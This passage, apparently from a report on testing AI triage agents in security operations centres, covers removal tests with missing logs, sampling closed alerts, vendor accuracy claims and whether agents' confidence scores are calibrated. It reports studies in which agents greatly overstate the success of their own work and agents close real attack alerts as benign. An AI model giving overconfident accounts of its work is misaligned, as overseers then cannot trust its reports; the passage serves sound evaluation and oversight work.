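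The test also needs real attacks with the decisive log missing. The most dangerous result is a change from "malicious" to "benign", because the agent would have closed the alert for a real attack just because it lacked that log.

Nobody seems to have published results from a test like this on SOC alerts. The nearest equivalent is Lin and colleagues' experiment with missing records.

Repeated runs matter because an agent's decision to stop varies from one run to the next. When Liu and colleagues ran their whole benchmark three times, GPT-5.5's result changed between runs on 16 per cent of the tasks where it should have stopped, and Kimi K2.5's on 37 per cent. The models' overall scores moved by only about three points. A single run can therefore give a fair estimate of an agent's average score but is a poor guide to how it would treat a particular alert next time.

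Repeated runs don't replace a larger set of alerts, though. If an agent makes no errors in n independent cases, its true error rate is probably below 3/n, a rule of thumb for the upper 95 per cent confidence limit. Sixty different alerts with no wrong closures would still be consistent with an error rate of 5 per cent.

### Sampling closed alerts

A removal test covers only the gaps engineers thought to create. To find others, analysts can review a sample of the alerts the agent closed in normal use. They should judge each alert before they see the agent's verdict, because a wrong "not malicious" verdict strongly influenced the analysts in Bono's trial.

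Purely random sampling is a slow way to find missed attacks. To show that fewer than 0.1 per cent of closed alerts are attacks, analysts would have to review about 3,000 and find none, which would cost $90,000 at $30 each. In the example with 10 attacks per 10,000 alerts, the agent closes about 32,000 alerts for every attack it misses. A monthly sample of 100 would almost never include a missed attack, whether or not the agent was handling gaps properly.

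It makes more sense to sample heavily from risky closures, such as those that rest on an empty search or concern an important server. Analysts can still estimate the overall rate if they weight each group by its share of all closures. A SOC can also simulate attacks on its own network. Since it knows how many attack alerts these should produce, it can measure the false-negative rate directly for the types of attack it simulates.

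### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

CrowdStrike (2025), a large security vendor, advertises over 98 per cent decision accuracy for its Charlotte AI triage agent. According to a footnote, this is the share of the agent's decisions that match those of the company's own expert analysts. The figure is useful evidence that the agent agrees with experienced people, but the post gives no separate figures for how often the agent misses attacks, stops, or should have stopped.

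D3 Security points out that 99 per cent accuracy on 10,000 alerts a day still means 100 wrong verdicts. If 10 of the alerts are attacks, those errors could be 100 false alarms, or 90 false alarms and every attack missed.

CrowdStrike also argues that reliable triage would let companies make their detection rules more sensitive, because the agent would handle the extra false alarms. Suppose this doubles the alerts to 20,000 and raises the number of attacks among them from 10 to 12. With AIDA's error rates, false escalations would rise from 117 to about 235, and the agent would catch about two more attacks. At the invented costs, roughly $3,500 of extra reviews would prevent $58,000 of losses. But this assumes that the error rates hold for the weaker signals, which measuring accuracy on the current alerts can't establish.

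A buyer should ask for counts instead of a percentage. The vendor should be able to report how many attack alerts and how many benign ones its agent closed, escalated and stopped on, first with complete logs and then with a decisive source missing.

### Whether stated confidence can set the threshold

Many agents attach a confidence score to each verdict. That score can be used to work out p in the closing rule only if it is calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time.

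Agents are often badly overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate whether finished code from an agent built on the same model solved a software task. Across 100 tasks, GPT-5.2 Codex predicted a 73 per cent success rate when the actual rate was 35 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77 per cent when the actual rate was 22 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61 per cent when it was 27 per cent. Telling the models to look for bugs first reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

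Statistical rescaling, which maps each stated score to the success rate observed at that score, almost eliminated GPT's calibration error, but it couldn't make the scores more informative. A successful piece of code still scored higher than a failed one only 58 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. In ALERT-BENCH, an agent that closed every alert with "82 per cent confident" would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help anyone find the attacks.

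The type of tool may also affect confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's confidence in its wrong answers with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, average confidence rose from 88 per cent without a search tool to 95 per cent in a version trained to search. On maths problems, a tool for running code lowered it. A SIEM query returns exact results, as code does, but it can miss relevant records, as a web search can. The finding is therefore a reason to test triage agents, but it doesn't predict the result.

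Confidence thresholds don't transfer well between models either. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), a study of AI coding of educational material, GPT-4o never gave a confidence score above 0.9, so a rule that accepted only scores above 0.9 would have sent all its work to people. Gemini Flash gave 0.7 or more to over 91 per cent of its answers. A SOC that changes its model should use labelled alerts to set the threshold again.

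Even a fairly good score may allow little automation when the error limit is strict. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that, with a 5 per cent error limit, only 11 to 20 per cent of automated exam grades qualified in the best runs. The closing rule's limit of 0.1 per cent is 50 times stricter.

To apply that limit using only confidence scores, a SOC would have to distinguish 99.9 per cent confidence from 99 per cent, and would need thousands of labelled alerts to check that the difference was real. Its own records are a better source for p. Analysts can group past alerts by detection rule and by whether the required searches were complete, then count how many in each group were attacks. The labels should come from blind reviews and simulated attacks, not from the agent's own closed tickets, because wrong labels would make the counts wrong.
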